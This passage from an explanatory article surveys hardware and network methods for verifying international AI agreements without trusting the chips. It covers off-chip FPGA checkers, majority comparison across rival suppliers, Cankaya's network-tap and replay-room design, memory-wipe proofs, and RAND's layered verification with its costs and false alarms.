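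Moving the mechanism off the chip shortens the accelerator's declaration, because the chip no longer needs a licence check or a secure meter. An inspector who finds either in the chip has found an undeclared function. The buyer can also choose an external device that can do little harm. A device that receives a copy of the traffic through a passive splitter cannot stop the accelerator. A gateway in the main line could cut the connection, but the chips would keep working. In an emergency the owner could bypass the gateway, though this might break the agreement.

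However, this does not remove any hidden function in the accelerator. FlexHEG's guarantee processor has the same limitation, and because it sits in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, the owner can examine it less easily than a device on an external cable.

The separate device could be an FPGA, with a circuit that the buyer compiles. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, who developed the low-cost infrared method, took this approach in Precursor, a pocket-sized computer announced in 2020 for keeping passwords and other secrets. The owner can compile a simple processor from public source code and load it onto Precursor's main chip, which is an FPGA. As in Petrie and Aarne's FPGA proposal, the foundry cannot predict where a particular circuit will sit.

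A buyer who compiles the circuit onto an FPGA does not have to trust a chip maker to have built the right circuit, but must still trust the FPGA's fixed circuits, which load the design and move data in and out. The ProASIC3 was an FPGA, and its undocumented key worked through a fixed test port. Precursor's owners also need the FPGA manufacturer's closed software to turn the source code into settings for the chip, so a corrupted compiler is again a risk.

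Speed limits the approach to small devices. In 2006 Ian Kuon and Jonathan Rose of the University of Toronto found that a circuit built only from programmable logic took up, on average, about 40 times as much area as the same circuit in a fixed chip and ran at roughly a third to a quarter of the speed. That would be acceptable for a licence checker, but an accelerator built this way could not compete with one built as a fixed chip.

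### Comparing rival suppliers' devices

Petrie and Aarne's idea of taking the majority answer from guarantee processors made by three manufacturers could also apply to the accelerators. Hidden functions could then change the result only if at least two suppliers had planted matching ones. The buyer would still have to control everything the devices send out, because comparing answers does not stop leaks.

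This works only if the suppliers are independent. Nvidia, AMD and Google all use TSMC to make their leading AI chips, so a change at the foundry could affect all three. An American chip and a Chinese one would make a better pair, because their makers and governments are unlikely to cooperate on a back door.

Comparing hashes is easy because every correct device produces the same one. AI calculations are harder to compare because processors round their results, and the order of additions affects the rounding. On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. Two accelerators that work correctly can therefore produce different results if they add the same numbers in a different order.

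Cankaya proposes that the owner record everything that affects the order of the calculations, including the chip model, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. Another machine can then reproduce the original rounding exactly. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a language model with four billion parameters, which is small by current standards, using software not yet optimised for speed.

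Running all the work twice would roughly double the computing required, so a checker would re-run a random sample. That sample would probably miss a chip that gives wrong results only on a rare input.

### A system with no mutually trusted chip

Cankaya's draft combines these ideas in a system for rival governments. One of its central claims is that "there is no need for mutually trusted chips". Each side trusts only processors from its own suppliers, and both sides inspect the simple optical parts that connect them.

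The most important of these is the passive splitter, which sends a copy of the light in one fibre down another. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together. It contains no logic, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. Both sides can remove splitters without warning and send them to a laboratory.

The system would check AI work as follows:

1. The verifier's devices, called network taps, hash all the traffic that enters or leaves a group of AI servers. The owner keeps the original data.
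2. The hashes travel to the verifier over a fibre with a splitter. The owner receives a copy and recalculates the hashes to confirm that the taps are sending nothing else.
3. Before the hashes leave, the owner's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back again, and changes its timing. This removes messages hidden in the light itself. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the owner has not altered the hashes.
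4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The owner supplies the matching data to an isolated room inside the data centre.
5. The room contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each re-runs the work and checks it against the agreed rules.
6. If the clusters agree, a short verdict leaves the room through another monitored link. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

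Even the fast processors in the room don't need to be trusted. A small, trusted device gives an ordinary accelerator the inputs but not the answer the owner reported, so the accelerator can't simply repeat that answer. The trusted device then compares the two results itself.

Cankaya would replace the room with zero-knowledge proofs if the computation they require falls far enough. Such a proof would show, without revealing a model's weights, that the model produced a given output. A faulty or malicious chip could not produce a valid proof of a wrong answer. But in the best example the draft cites, one GPU took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, a rate of about 108 proofs a day.

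The draft also relies on deterrence. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught is greater than the expected gain. If that loss were 50 times the expected gain, any detection rate above 2 per cent should be enough. This works against someone who needs to stay undetected for a long time, such as an owner running forbidden jobs or a chip maker copying data.

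Deterrence works less well against a kill switch. An attacker needs to keep the switch secret only until using it, perhaps at the start of a war, when losing future chip sales would hardly matter. The draft assumes that a malicious verifier wants to steal the owner's secrets, and does not address one that wants to shut down the data centre. The owner would still need spare capacity from another supplier in case of a shutdown.

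### What engineers have built

No one has yet built the complete system. Cankaya and colleagues simulated their gateway in Python at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a typical 100-gigabit data-centre link. They expect a hardware demonstration to take a small engineering team a few months. Reaching 100 gigabits per second looks achievable, because researchers at Rice University had already built an active warden that could handle such links from a programmable network switch. Their design, however, assumes that everyone trusts the switch.

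TrustGuard, which Cankaya cites as a precedent, puts a small "sentry" between an untrusted processor and the outside world. The sentry rechecks the processor's calculations before letting any result out. A prototype sentry, built on an FPGA, took only 3,543 lines of hardware code, short enough that a formal proof might be practical. Another project, SAFER PATH, was designed to compare different processors, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on one FPGA, so it did not test whether using different processors catches a hidden function.

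The engineering firm Amodo Design has tested a way to prove that a computer has erased its memory. The verifier sends a starting value, from which the computer calculates enough data to fill its memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows one millisecond for each reply. The tested processor could calculate about 40,900 hashes in that time, but recalculating a missing value would take at least 65,536. A correct reply therefore shows that the data was in memory.

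samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, reports that the firm erased more than 1,900 megabytes of a Raspberry Pi's 2 gigabytes of memory. Based on tests with Nvidia's H200, the firm estimates that a server tray with newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes, or more than 24 hours if the wipe included its disks. An owner could use a wipe to clear one customer's data before the next customer arrived. But the proof covers only memory that the verifier knows about, so it would miss an undeclared store inside the chip.

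### Several layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, recommend using several methods so that one failure does not defeat the whole system. They describe six layers:

- security features built into AI chips
- network taps
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals
- whistleblower programmes
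- interviews with staff
- national intelligence gathering

Of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues describe, only the first depends on the AI chip's own security features. They think any one layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance without the others. A buyer could therefore argue for an agreement that leaves out the on-chip layer, at least once the alternatives work. Baker and colleagues expect that people will be able to circumvent the two technical layers outside the chip until researchers make substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people could start sooner, but they are less predictable.

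These layers check what the owner does with the chips, and most would reveal little about hidden functions. Whistleblower programmes could be an exception if they also covered chip makers, because the engineers who built a back door would know about it.

Harack and colleagues propose two technical methods that could run in parallel, one using the confidential-computing features already in some AI chips and the other using network taps. Both send data for checking to a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. A back door in the chips might defeat the first method without affecting the second. The neutral data centre is a weakness of both, and the owner would have to send its secrets there. Cankaya's checking room avoids that transfer, but every monitored site might then need its own room.

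### Cost, blame and undeclared data centres

The monitoring equipment appears affordable. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that tapping a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01 per cent of what the data centre costs. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment. Tapping the much heavier traffic between AI chips would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. It is also harder, because a splitter weakens the light in the original fibre and cannot copy signals from the copper cables used over short distances. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* estimates that the parts for enclosures, sensors and jamming would add less than 1 per cent to the cluster's cost. Nobody has yet installed such equipment on this scale, and the estimates leave out the cost of guards and inspectors.

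Exact replay could burden the owner more. In the comments on the LessWrong version of Cankaya's draft, one reader argued that a single unpredictable component in the software would make exact replay fail, and that freezing all the software would slow everyone's work. Cankaya replied that much of the software for running finished models already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this but said training would be much harder to replay. Cankaya suggests starting with finished models, which would leave training less closely checked at first.

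The checking room needs stricter security than the rest of the data centre, because the verifier's processors handle the owner's secrets there and even a few leaked bits could matter. The room might need only three server racks, though, so the owner could shield and guard it much more heavily. A rigged processor could also leak one bit by returning a different result from the others, so the two sides would have to agree in advance how many faults to tolerate.

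A disagreement might come from a software bug, a stray particle that flipped a bit, or cheating, so it does not show who is to blame. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day, so even one false alarm per million would produce at least one every day. Deterrence suffers if inspectors get used to dismissing alarms, but treating every alarm as a violation could make the agreement collapse. Cankaya proposes testing the system for common false alarms and agreeing on steps for an investigation, but leaves those steps for others to work out. Investigators could repeat the job on fresh equipment from each supplier and send the original parts to a laboratory, though some disputes would probably remain unresolved.

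None of this equipment can monitor a data centre that the verifier does not know about. When another reader pointed out that the plan would need trusted chip tracking, Cankaya agreed that the problem was very important but treated it as outside the draft's scope. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centres as a separate goal, which intelligence agencies and whistleblowers could help with. Governments could also compare chip makers' sales records with the number of chips that inspectors count at declared sites. If those records proved unreliable, a regulator would have a strong reason to ask for location reporting in the chip, and the buyer would again have to consider whether the chip had hidden capabilities.
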